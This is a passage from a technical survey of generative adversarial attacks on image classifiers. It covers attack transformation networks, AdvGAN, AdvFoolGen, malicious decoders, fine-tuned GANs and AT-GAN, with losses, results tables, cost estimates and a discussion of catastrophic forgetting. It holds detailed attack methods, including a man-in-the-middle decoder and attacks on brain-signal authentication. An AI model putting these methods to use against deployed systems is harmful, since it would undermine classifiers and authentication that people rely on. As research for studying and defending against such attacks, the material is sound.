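where $g_\theta(x)$ is the finished image and $f$ gives the class probabilities. The first term keeps the image close to the original, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. The second term compares the classifier's output with a wanted output $r$, which Baluja and Fischer obtain by reranking. They take the classifier's output for the original image, raise the target class to 1.5 times the highest probability, and rescale everything to add up to 1.

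Suppose the classifier gives an image of a 3 the probabilities 0.80 for 3, 0.15 for 8 and 0.05 for 7, and the target is 7. Reranking raises the value for 7 to 1.20, and rescaling then gives the desired output of 0.56 for 7, 0.37 for 3 and 0.07 for 8. Baluja and Fischer keep the other classes in order because they expect this to require smaller changes to the image than the simpler choice of giving 7 a probability of 1. Training needs no true labels, since the desired output is computed from the classifier's output.

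On MNIST they tried three designs of the autoencoding version and trained ten networks for each, one per digit. With $\beta=0.01$, the classifier chose the target digit for 62% to 69% of the images, depending on the design. With $\beta=0.001$, it did so for 89% to 96%, but the digits looked less like the originals. In more than 90% of the successful attacks, the classifier still ranked the original digit second.

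Another of their experiments shows that a success rate can be misleading. They passed 1,000 images through all ten networks in a row, so that each network altered the output of the one before. For 741 images, every network in the chain succeeded. When each network received the original image instead, all ten succeeded for only 283. The chain succeeded more often because each network faded the digit a little more, and by the ninth step most images were unrecognisable.

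On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, then a leading classifier, using four target classes. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 validation images that the classifier assigned to the target class.

| Version | Network (parameters) | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Base-Deconv (3.4 million) | 66.0 | 56.5 | 0.2 | 43.2 |
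| Perturbation | Conv-FC (233.7 million) | 79.9 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 85.6 |
| Autoencoding | Base-Deconv (3.4 million) | 83.0 | 92.1 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Autoencoding | Resize-Conv (3.8 million) | 69.8 | 61.4 | 91.1 | 80.2 |
| Autoencoding | Conv-Deconv (12.8 million) | 56.6 | 75.0 | 87.3 | 79.1 |

The perturbation version failed completely on the volcano class, which is odd because Baluja and Fischer used only that class to choose their training settings.

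The perturbation networks also added nearly the same pattern to every image. One put a faint soccer ball in the same corner each time. The two-dimensional example from the previous section suggests why this can work. The classifier's score there was $x_1+5x_2-0.5$, and the data lay on the horizontal axis. Moving every point down by 0.3 lowers every score by 1.5, which changes the label of all positive points with $x_1$ below 2. A search tailored to the point $(1,0)$ can change its label with a move of only 0.098, but the fixed move doesn't require a separate search for each point.

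The autoencoding networks adapted their changes to each image. They could not redraw sharp edges exactly, so the first term of the loss was already high there, and further changes raised it relatively little. In a photograph of a dog, many of the networks barely changed the sky and altered the edges of the face.

According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Hayes and Danezis trained an attacker network that cut a classifier's accuracy from 99.4% to 0.77% on MNIST and from 91.4% to 6.8% on CIFAR10.

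Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *An Autoencoder-based Method for Targeted Attack on Deep Neural Network Models*, dropped the reranking. Their attack, AE4DNN, trains an autoencoder $g$ for one target class with the loss

$$\frac{1-\beta}{d}\,\|x-g(x)\|_2^2+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(g(x)),\,t\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives the target class a high probability. Here a larger $\beta$ favours the attack. To choose it, they measure both parts on the untrained autoencoder and require the distance part to be at least as large as the attack part. If $D$ is the average squared distance per pixel and $C$ is the average cross-entropy, this means $(1-\beta)D\ge\beta C$, or $\beta\le D/(D+C)$. On MNIST the limit was about 0.015.

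Nguyen and colleagues trained on 1,000 digits with 7 as the only target. On new digits, AE4DNN succeeded 67.7% of the time, and their version of the autoencoding ATN succeeded 39% of the time with changes of about the same size. These changes were large, with an average $L_2$ size of about 6.3, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.23 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. When both attacks made smaller changes, of about 4.7, the rates were 7.5% and 7.1%, so the new loss hardly helped at that size.

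### Adding a discriminator

A distance penalty treats a smudge and a natural-looking stroke alike if they are equally large. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, therefore added a discriminator, which makes their attack, AdvGAN, a kind of GAN. The generator takes an image $x$ and outputs a change $G(x)$. Its training loss has three parts:

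$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is a margin loss, here the lead of the highest-scoring other class over the target class. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ is the usual GAN loss, with images of the original class as the real data. The last part,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\;\|G(x)\|_2-c)\big]$$

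costs nothing until the change exceeds a chosen size $c$. A plain distance penalty, by contrast, also discourages changes that are already small.

Xiao and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on MNIST, with changes to each pixel limited to 0.3. A loss similar to Baluja and Fischer's, combining $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ with a plain distance penalty, gave a success rate of 86.2%. The rate was 91.1% with the hinge instead of the plain penalty, and 98.3% when the discriminator was also added. The discriminator's large effect is surprising because its purpose is to make the images realistic. Xiao and colleagues report only one figure for each loss, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

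They also attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, and succeeded on all 100 test photographs. Asked which looked more realistic, people chose the attacked photograph over the original 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. This is weak evidence that the discriminator made the attacks look more realistic, because changes this small would be hard to see even if the attack were trained without a discriminator.

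Training AdvGAN requires the target classifier because the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ has to pass through it. After training, the attacker only computes $x+G(x)$, without a loss or gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, instead requires computing a gradient through the classifier for every new image. Xiao and colleagues call their setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker can continue the attack without access to the classifier after training.

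If the attacker never has the target's weights, Xiao and colleagues train a copy of the target on its outputs and attack the copy. The copy may not match the target on adversarial examples, because they differ from the copy's training data. They therefore alternate between training the generator against the copy and correcting the copy with the target's outputs on the new adversarial examples.

### AdvFoolGen

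AdvGAN always makes the same change to a given image, because nothing in its generator is random. *AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2021) uses a VAE-GAN to produce many different adversarial images from one original. The input has four channels, three for the colour image and one for greyscale noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1. As in any VAE, the encoder outputs a distribution over codes, and the decoder turns a random draw from it into a three-channel image. A discriminator compares this image with the original, and the target classifier labels both.

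Four weighted losses train the generator, with weights that add up to 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{S}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{af}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}}$ is the VAE's divergence term, $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the $L_2$ distance between the original and the output, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ is the GAN loss. Ding and colleagues update the discriminator five times for each generator update, a schedule they take from the Wasserstein GAN to keep training stable.

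The fooling loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{af}}$ pushes the image towards the two classes that the classifier considers least likely. The published formula seems to contain a misprint, since read literally it would reward moving away from them. The description in the text corresponds to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{af}}=-\log p_1-\log p_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the classifier's probabilities for those two classes. Because they cannot add up to more than 1, the loss is lowest when both are ½. If the classifier were certain of one of them, the other probability would be 0 and the loss would be infinite. The best output for this loss is therefore an image exactly on the boundary between two unlikely classes. Ding and colleagues chose such regions because real images rarely fall there.

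The AdvFoolGen paper says that the attack requires no access to the target's parameters or gradients. But the fooling loss depends on the target's output, and ordinary training can only reduce it by backpropagating through the target. The paper describes no way of estimating those gradients from queries. Unless its training used such a method, AdvFoolGen, like AdvGAN, needs access to the classifier during training but not afterwards.

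The next table gives Ding and colleagues' initial fooling ratio, the percentage of test images whose predicted label changes when no defence is in place. The top-5 column uses the classifier's five most likely labels instead of the first. TinyImageNet is a 200-class version of ImageNet with smaller images. Iterative FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner (C&W) search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP) is an encoder-decoder that outputs a change to add to the image.

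| Attack | CIFAR10 | TinyImageNet, top-1 | TinyImageNet, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.8 | 88.6 | 75.2 |
| Iterative FGSM | 99 | 100 | 98.9 |
| DeepFool | 99 | 99 | 83.8 |
| C&W | 100 | 99.1 | 90.6 |
| GAP | 82 | 95.0 | 87.0 |
| AdvFoolGen | 68.5–78.4 | 95.4–97.7 | 90.1–93.1 |

AdvFoolGen's figures are ranges because the ratio changed during training. On CIFAR10 it was the weakest attack in the comparison, even though it had no fixed limit on pixel changes and the two FGSM attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.07. On TinyImageNet it did better than FGSM and GAP.

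The images keep the colours and some of the shapes of the originals but visibly differ from them. Ding and colleagues describe them as lying between ordinary adversarial examples and "fooling images", which look like noise to a person, and consider it unfair to a defence to give them their original labels. Many of the images may have no clear true label, and so may not count as adversarial examples. Ding and colleagues did not ask people to label them, and they base their argument for the attack on how well it works after the classifier is retrained.

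### Replacing only the decoder

Some systems already contain an autoencoder. A sensor might compress its images into codes and send them to a server that decodes and classifies them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models*, consider an attacker who can replace only the decoder in such a system. The sensor and the classifier work as before, but the new decoder produces adversarial images.

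The attacker first trains an ordinary VAE. If the system's encoder is a different one, the attacker sends it images, collects the codes, and trains the decoder to turn those codes back into the images. The encoder's weights then stay fixed while the decoder trains on

$$c\cdot L_{\text{adv}}+\big\|g_\theta(e(x))-x\big\|_2$$

where $e$ is the encoder, $g_\theta$ is the decoder, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is a margin loss like that of AdvGAN. Because the decoder can already reconstruct images when this second stage starts, the attacker can switch to another target class without repeating the first stage.

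With access to the classifier's weights, targeted attacks succeeded about 98% of the time on MNIST and more than 99% on CIFAR10. The rates were almost the same without access to the encoder's weights. Wang and colleagues counted only images that the classifier labelled correctly both before and after an ordinary VAE reconstructed them, so its reconstruction errors do not inflate these rates.

The changes were larger than AdvGAN's. On CIFAR10 their average $L_2$ size was 4.8, compared with 1.8 for AdvGAN and 0.16 for C&W. Much of this is blur from the VAE, which the ordinary decoder also produces. In a system that always decodes its images, someone checking them would be used to the blur.

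### Changes since 2025

Recent attack generators mostly keep this basic design and remove particular limitations. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, wanted to apply AdvGAN's generator several times in a row, as PGD does with its steps. They found that the changes grew rapidly, because the generator treated each altered image as a new original. Their generator therefore receives the first image as well as the latest version:

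$$x^{t}=\mathrm{clip}\big(x^{t-1}+G(x^{t-1},\,x^0)\big)$$

One penalty limits the size of each step, and another limits the distance from $x^0$. The second is necessary because ten small steps in the same direction add up to a large change. Zhang and colleagues report higher success rates than AdvGAN's and focus mostly on transfer.

Baronov and colleagues apply attack generators to time series such as electricity use. During training, the generator $G$ changes the series $x$ by $\varepsilon\tanh(G(x))$, which is smooth and never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size. When they attack, they replace tanh with the sign, so that every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$. If the generator outputs 0.2 at some point, the change there is about $0.2\varepsilon$ in training and $\varepsilon$ in the attack. This makes the attack stronger, but they never test these exact changes during training.

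The researchers also have a multi-step version. Sending gradients through all the steps takes a lot of memory, so training starts with a few steps and gradually adds more. Another variant runs iterative FGSM on the training data once, stores the resulting changes, and trains the generator to reproduce them. Training the generator then needs no gradients from the classifier, although computing the stored changes did. Baronov and colleagues describe their setting as black-box, but both this variant and the main method use the classifier's gradients at some point.

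*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) describes an attack on brain-signal authentication in which the attacker sees only whether the system accepts or rejects a recording. A VAE encodes the recording into a distribution over 32 numbers, and its decoder turns a random draw from that distribution into a change to the signal. The VAE is trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes a change more likely if it led to the answer the attacker wanted. Baluja and Fischer had suggested REINFORCE for their own networks in 2017. The random draw is useful here because each pass tries a different change. Each yes-or-no answer carries little information, so this kind of training usually takes many queries.

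The same paper rules out a GAN on the grounds that the attacker cannot get gradients through the discriminator. That is true if the authentication system is the discriminator. In AdvGAN, the discriminator is the attacker's own network, so its gradients are always available, and the attacker lacks the classifier's gradients instead.

ATNs and AE4DNN need a separate network for each target class. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents a single generator that takes an example image of the target class as a second input. One example is enough at attack time, even for a class the generator wasn't trained on. This generator could replace the thousand networks otherwise needed to target every ImageNet class.

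*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, describes two further changes. Some attackers transform the images during training to give the generator more varied inputs. Others use diffusion models or other pretrained generative models, which tend to give more natural-looking results.

### The cost of training once

A trained generator is fast in all the published timings, but how much faster it is than a search varies widely. The table gives the time per adversarial example. Wang and colleagues took their measurements on MNIST, and Xiao and colleagues do not name their dataset.

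| Attack | Xiao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious decoder | – | 0.0002 s |
| AdvGAN | under 0.00001 s | 0.00185 s |
| FGSM | 0.00006 s | 1.88 s |
| C&W | more than 10.8 s | 77.5 s |

The two FGSM times differ by a factor of about 30,000. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, which takes far less than two seconds for a small MNIST network on a graphics card. The slower time probably includes setup work repeated for every image. Wang and colleagues claim that their decoder is 10,000 times faster than attacks that search, and for FGSM that claim depends on the slower time. If the generator and the classifier are about the same size, the generator should be perhaps two or three times faster than FGSM. The advantage over C&W is real and very large, because C&W runs the classifier many times for each image.

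None of these times include training. If training takes $T$ seconds, a search takes $s$ seconds per image and the trained generator takes $g$, training pays off once the number of images exceeds

$$N=\frac{T}{s-g}$$

Going by timings from Nguyen and colleagues, training an autoencoder to attack MNIST images takes less total time than running L-BFGS, an older optimisation attack, once there are more than roughly 330 images. Training their autoencoder, AE4DNN, and attacking 1,000 images took about 1 minute, and it then handled 10,000 new images in 1.6 seconds. L-BFGS took about 3 minutes for the same 1,000 images, or 0.18 seconds each. C&W took about 30 minutes, which would lower the estimate to about 33 images, but the smallest change it made in that test was 13.4. Its average change on MNIST was 0.9 in tests by Wang and colleagues, so Nguyen and colleagues may have set it up badly or measured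 the change differently.

These estimates also don't account for outputs that fail to fool the classifier. AE4DNN succeeded on at most 661 of its 1,000 training images, so an attacker who needs a particular image to work may still have to run a search.

On ImageNet, training takes much more computation. Baluja and Fischer trained each ATN for 6,400 steps on 20 images at a time, which makes 128,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier. The latent search of Stutz and colleagues takes at most 200 passes per image, so 128,000 passes would be enough to search on at least 640 images. PGD with 40 steps could attack 3,200. Each ATN also covers only one target class, and the total excludes the runs that Baluja and Fischer used to choose their settings. They still describe the amount of computation as small, because an ATN trains in hours and the classifier took weeks.

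For an attacker with millions of images and a classifier that does not change, using a generator clearly takes less computation. The generator of Zhang and colleagues processes up to 335.5 images per second against Inception-v3, and at that rate a million photographs would take about 50 minutes. The advantage is less certain in adversarial training, because the classifier changes with every batch and a generator trained against an earlier version may stop working. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN could speed up adversarial training, but their timings leave out the time needed to keep the generator up to date.

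## Fine-tuning a pretrained generator to attack, and what it forgets

An attacker can fine-tune a GAN that already produces realistic images, using an added loss that rewards fooling the target classifier. This saves most of the time needed to train an attack generator from random weights, especially if the attacker can download the GAN. But fine-tuning changes the same weights that make the images realistic, so the generator may lose realism as it gets better at fooling the classifier.

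Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, described an early version of this approach. The generator takes a random code, a class to draw, and the wrong label the classifier is meant to give the image. The attack loss counts only images the classifier does not yet give that label. Without this restriction, training kept changing images that already fooled the classifier, and 1s and 7s meant to be classified as 2s developed spots at their ends that made them look more like 2s.

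For CIFAR10, Tsai retrained an existing GAN and reports that this generally takes only a few epochs. Some of the resulting images were unconvincing. Tsai attributes this to the original GAN, arguing that retraining changes its output very little, but supports the argument only with example images from before and after retraining, not with measurements.

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* that a pretrained generator is a good starting point because realistic images fill a small part of input space, while adversarial examples seem to lie close to almost any point in it. A generator that already produces realistic images may therefore need to change them only slightly to make them adversarial. A generator with random weights first has to learn to produce realistic images, and the attack loss can pull it towards unrealistic ones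 before it succeeds.

### Two losses in conflict

Dunn and colleagues also use a GAN that takes a class $y$ as input. The discriminator continues to train during the attack, and the target classifier $f$ stays fixed. For an untargeted attack, the loss on a generated image $\hat{x}$ is a margin loss:

$$\ell_{\text{att}}=f(\hat{x})_y-\max_{c\neq y}f(\hat{x})_c$$

It is positive while the classifier is right and negative once the classifier is wrong. A targeted attack uses the same kind of margin loss as AdvGAN. The generator must also keep its ordinary GAN loss, $\ell_{\text{GAN}}$, low.

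The obvious approach is to minimise the sum of the two losses. To see why this worked badly, Dunn and colleagues computed the cosine of the angle between the two gradients at each training step:

$$\frac{\nabla\ell_{\text{GAN}}\cdot\nabla\ell_{\text{att}}}{\|\nabla\ell_{\text{GAN}}\|\,\|\nabla\ell_{\text{att}}\|}$$

A value of 1 means the same update improves both losses, and −1 means any small update that improves one makes the other worse. Two random directions would rarely give a value more than 0.001 from zero. When the GAN started from random weights, the value moved towards −1 during training.

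Suppose the cosine between the attack and GAN gradients is −0.9 and both gradients have length 1. A descent step using their sum then reduces each loss only a tenth as fast as a step using that loss's gradient alone, because $1-0.9=0.1$. If the attack gradient is twice as long, the step increases the GAN loss, because $1-2\times0.9=-0.8$. The images become less realistic even though training still includes the GAN loss.

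Some of this conflict is unavoidable. At a minimum of the sum, the two gradients cancel, so unless both are zero they point in exactly opposite directions. A value near −1 could therefore mean that training has settled on a compromise, though not necessarily a good one.

When Dunn and colleagues began with a trained GAN, the conflict between the losses was much weaker and the images looked better. Pretraining didn't resolve it completely, so they also changed how they combined the losses.

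### The product and the attack rate

A plain sum keeps rewarding the generator for fooling the classifier more and more confidently, even when the image already fools it. Dunn and colleagues instead multiply the two losses after passing each through a function $s$:

$$\ell_{\text{finetune}}=s(\ell_{\text{GAN}})\cdot s(\ell_{\text{att}}),\qquad s(\ell)=\begin{cases}1+e^{\ell}&\text{if }\ell\le 0\\ 2+\ell&\text{if }\ell>0\end{cases}$$

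Their formula also has a confidence setting, which they leave at 0. Above zero, $s$ rises in a straight line. Below zero, it flattens out towards 1, so there is little left to gain. By the product rule, the gradient is

$$s'(\ell_{\text{GAN}})\,s(\ell_{\text{att}})\,\nabla\ell_{\text{GAN}}+s(\ell_{\text{GAN}})\,s'(\ell_{\text{att}})\,\nabla\ell_{\text{att}}$$

If an image has a GAN loss of 0 and an attack loss of 3, the classifier is still clearly right, and the GAN gradient has a weight of 5 and the attack gradient a weight of 2. If the attack loss is −3, the image already fools the classifier, and the weights are about 1.05 and 0.1, so nearly all of the update goes toward making the image realistic.

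The same rule is less meaningful for the GAN loss. The main GAN that Dunn and colleagues used on MNIST is a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator outputs a score for each image instead of a probability. Adding a constant to every score leaves the discriminator's loss unchanged, so a score of zero does not correspond to any particular level of realism. The threshold at which $s$ counts an image as realistic enough is therefore partly arbitrary.

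The attack loss still dominated. Almost 100% of the generated images soon fooled the classifier, but they were visibly unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues therefore added the attack rate $\mu$, the probability that a training step uses $\ell_{\text{finetune}}$ instead of the ordinary GAN loss alone. They usually set $\mu=0.1$. Raising the rate makes more images fool the classifier but makes them less realistic.

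### How much realism the generator loses

Dunn and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier proven to keep the same label for 94.2% of test digits when each pixel changes by up to 0.1. They then showed paid online workers one generated digit among nine real ones and asked which was generated. If the generated digits were indistinguishable from real ones, the workers would miss them 90% of the time. They missed 50% of those from the fine-tuned generator and 53% of those from the same GAN before fine-tuning.

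This comparison may understate the loss of realism because it includes only digits that fooled the classifier. The original GAN rarely produced such digits, and those few were probably among its worst. Its typical digits may have been much more realistic than the 53% figure indicates. In a separate test, Dunn and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier with no guarantee, and the workers missed 60% of the digits. Fooling a more robust classifier therefore seems to reduce realism more.

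Dunn and colleagues also compared their method with the latent search of Song, Shu and colleagues, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged. People shown one generated and one real image picked the generated one as more realistic 24% of the time when it came from the fine-tuned generator and 21.8% when it came from latent search. If they couldn't tell generated images from real ones, they would pick the generated one 50% of the time. By this measure, fine-tuning reduced realism no more than searching an unchanged GAN did, although the two results come from different GANs and different judges.

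The loss was much clearer on ImageNet. Dunn and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained BigGAN, then the leading image GAN, against ResNet-152, a standard classifier. In the untargeted attack, more than 99% of its images fooled the classifier within 40 steps, compared with about 100,000 steps to train BigGAN from scratch. Targeted attacks were harder, typically taking on the order of 100 steps before more than 10% of the images received the target label, and the Inception Score typically fell from 70 to 12. By that measure, BigGAN went from slightly better than the best GANs of mid-2018 to about as good as the best of mid-2017.

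To compute the Inception Score, a standard ImageNet classifier labels the generated images:

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(c|\hat{x})\,\|\,p(c)\big)\Big)$$

Here $p(c|\hat{x})$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ for one image, and $p(c)$ is its average over all images. The score is high if the predictions are confident for each image and varied across images. If every prediction is certain and the labels are spread evenly over $k$ classes, the score is $k$.

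Because the score depends on a classifier, a successful attack can lower it without making the images look worse. If many images also fool the scoring classifier into giving the target label, the labels become less varied and the score falls. But this effect would have to be very strong to explain the whole drop. If the classifier were initially certain of every label and its predictions were spread evenly over 70 classes, about 57% of the images would have to move to the target label before the score fell to 12. Most of the drop is more likely a real loss of quality or variety, though the attack could also have made the scoring classifier less confident.

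Dunn and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the ImageNet pictures, and they give no Inception Score for the untargeted attack. They speculate that much longer fine-tuning would let the discriminator restore some of the lost realism, but they did not test this.

### Staying close to the original generator

Wang, He and Hopcroft (2019), in *AT-GAN*, keep the images realistic in another way. They first train an ordinary GAN that takes a class as input, then make a copy of its generator. The original, $G_0$, stays fixed while the copy, $G$, learns to attack. In simplified notation, the loss for a code $z$ and class $y$ is

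$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(G(z,y)),\,y_t\big)+\beta\,\big\|G_0(z,y)+P-G(z,y)\big\|_2$$

where $y_t$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, CE is the cross-entropy, and $P$ is a small amount of random noise. The second stage has no discriminator. An image counts as realistic if it is close to the image that the original generator draws from the same code.

The penalty helps preserve the original image's realism and label, because a small enough change to a convincing 7 will usually leave it a convincing 7. It also keeps the images varied, since different codes have to give different images whenever the original generator's outputs differ. Without the penalty, the generator could draw the same successful image for every code.

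However, the penalty also discourages large changes that would be realistic. Suppose the original generator draws an upright 7 for some code. A slanted 7 might fool the classifier and look just as natural, but its penalty would be high because many pixels differ. The GAN loss of Dunn and colleagues does not penalize such an image as long as the discriminator accepts it. And if $G_0$ draws an unreadable digit, the penalty still keeps $G$ close to it.

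The weight $\beta$ sets how close the two generators stay. Because of the noise $P$, very small changes to the image barely increase the distance. If $P$ has length $r$ and the attack changes the image by $\delta$, the distance is usually about $\sqrt{r^2+\|\delta\|^2}$. With $r=1$, a change of length 0.5 increases it only from 1 to about 1.12. As $\beta$ grows, the best change shrinks to a small step along the classifier's gradient, so Wang and colleagues compare this case to FGSM, the one-step attack on pixels.

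The AT-GAN paper calls its images unrestricted because they don't start from real images. Dunn and colleagues object that the penalty on large changes keeps the images from being truly unrestricted, yet doesn't guarantee that they stay within a fixed distance of a realistic image. Both objections seem right. AT-GAN behaves much like a pixel attack on generated images, with a penalty on large changes instead of a limit.

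AT-GAN had success rates against undefended classifiers of 98.7% to 99.9% on MNIST and 96.1% to 99.9% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. These rates assume that every image keeps its intended label, which Dunn and colleagues consider unlikely.

Wang and colleagues also claim to prove that if the penalty is small enough for every code, the attack images have almost the same distribution as the original generator's images. Their proof wrongly treats a small distance between two images as a small difference between two probability densities. In the two-dimensional example from the section on latent search, all data lie on a line. If every point moves only 0.01 off the line, the old and new distributions no longer overlap, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is infinite. The paper's results also contradict the claim. One of its MNIST classifiers mislabelled 0.9% of real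 digits and 98.7% of AT-GAN's, which would be impossible if the two sets had nearly the same distribution.

The name of the attack by Wang and colleagues can be confused with ATGAN, a defence from *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN* (2021) that builds adversarial training into GAN training. In the attack's name, AT stands for "adversarial transferring", which means turning an ordinary generator into an attack generator. It does not refer to fooling other classifiers, which Wang and colleagues test separately.

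### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "catastrophic forgetting" to McCloskey and Cohen, who found that networks trained on one task after another tended to forget the earlier ones. Researchers in continual learning try to prevent this.

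The survey measures forgetting by testing the network on each old task right after training on it and again at the end, then averaging the changes in score. For a generator, the score can be the Inception Score, where higher is better. If realism is BigGAN's first task and the targeted attack its second, the change is $12-70=-58$, and the negative value means that the generator has forgotten something.

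Networks usually forget an old task because they are no longer trained on it, but Dunn and colleagues kept training BigGAN on realism in about nine out of ten steps. Part of the loss of quality may therefore come from the attack itself rather than from forgetting.

Replay is the simplest remedy for forgetting. The trainer mixes saved examples from the old task with the new ones, or trains a generative model to produce substitutes for the old examples. The attack rate has a similar effect, because the ordinary GAN steps keep using real images.

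Another remedy penalises changes to weights that matter for the old task. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds this term to the loss for the new task:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The importance $F_i$ is the squared gradient of the old task's loss with respect to that weight. With $\lambda=1$, changing a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5 if its importance is 100, but only 0.00005 if its importance is 0.01. The network can then learn the new task mostly by changing weights that had little effect on the old one.

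Historical averaging is a cruder version of this penalty. It pulls the network towards a running average of its own recent weights, and all weights count equally.

Distillation, by contrast, lets the weights change freely and penalises differences between the outputs of the old and new networks. AT-GAN's distance penalty works much like this, with the original generator as the old network. Neither Wang, He and Hopcroft nor Dunn and colleagues apply a penalty like EWC's to the generator's weights, so the effect of such a penalty on an attack generator is unknown.

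### Forgetting in the discriminator and in the generator

Most evidence on forgetting in GANs concerns the discriminator. The fake images it trains on change as the generator changes, so it may learn to recognise the current fakes and forget how to recognise older ones.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training Is a Continual Learning Problem*, measured this forgetting directly. While training a GAN on MNIST, they saved a set of 70,000 generated digits at regular intervals. They then trained a new discriminator on each set in turn, testing it on the earlier sets as they went. Its accuracy on the previous set dropped sharply each time it moved to a new one. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) made the drop smaller but did not prevent it.

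In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) show how forgetting can disrupt training. Their real data form eight clusters in a circle, but their generator produces points in only one small region at a time. When the discriminator learns to reject points in that region, the generator moves on to the next. By step 3,500, the discriminator classifies fake points from step 3,000 as real, so the generator can return to regions it has left. In this experiment, it went round the circle indefinitely.

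Liang and colleagues tested the remedies on similar data. The table gives the generated points' average Inception Score over ten runs after different kinds of discriminator training. Real data would score about 7.87.

| Discriminator training | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.8 ± 2.3 |
| Penalty towards zero weights | 6.0 ± 1.7 |
| Penalty towards averaged weights | 7.3 ± 0.2 |
| EWC, best setting | 7.7 ± 0.1 |

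EWC did better than averaged weights in all three settings Thanh-Tung and Tran tried, although its worst score was only 7.5. The gains were smaller on real images, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated and real images and is lower for better generators. On CIFAR10, EWC lowered the distance from 41.4 to 34.8 for a standard convolutional GAN, but only from 30.2 to 29.7 for a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. This is likely because gradient penalties already reduce forgetting, as Thanh-Tung and Tran suggest. The MNIST attack of Dunn and colleagues and AT-GAN both build on this kind of Wasserstein GAN, so EWC in the discriminator would probably help them little, and AT-GAN's second stage has no discriminator.

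Forgetting in the generator is a separate problem. Thanh-Tung and Tran point out that the generator's task also changes, because it has to fool one discriminator after another, but they study forgetting only in the discriminator. Seff and colleagues trained a generator on one class after another and used EWC to keep it from forgetting earlier classes, though they did not train it to attack a classifier.

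No one seems to have tracked forgetting in an attack generator over the course of its training. The closest evidence is the fall in BigGAN's Inception Score, which was measured only before and after the attack. For MNIST, Dunn and colleagues show digits generated from the same codes at several points over 45,000 fine-tuning steps, but they do not score the digits. Their work also does not show whether a generator loses earlier attacks, because in their adversarial-training experiment they return it to its pretrained weights before every round.

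A researcher could test whether forgetting makes a generator's outputs less realistic than the attack requires. They would fine-tune several copies of one generator with the same attack loss, using replay or elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on only some of them, and compare the copies' realism once they fool the classifier equally often. If the copies trained with replay or EWC were clearly more realistic, the others must have lost realism that the attack did not require.

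## Whether generated examples stay on the manifold and keep their label

A latent search can fail to produce an on-manifold adversarial example in two ways. The decoder's outputs may not match the real data, or the image may no longer show its original class.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) divides misclassified images into three kinds: valid images that keep the intended label, such as an odd but readable 9; valid images that show a different digit; and images that don't look like digits at all. Only the first kind are adversarial examples, but all three raise the attack success rate unless someone checks the images.

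### Errors before the attack begins

Encoding and decoding changes table rows as well as photographs, even if the attacker doesn't alter the latent code. He and colleagues report how many category values their VAE restores. On the Phishing dataset it restores 95.5% of them, but each row has 29 category columns, so the average row comes back with about 1.3 wrong values. On the German credit data, which have 11 such columns, about 2.9 are wrong. On the Adult dataset the VAE restores 98.6% of the values, which leaves about one error in every nine rows. A GAN that they tried on Adult restored only 11.6%.

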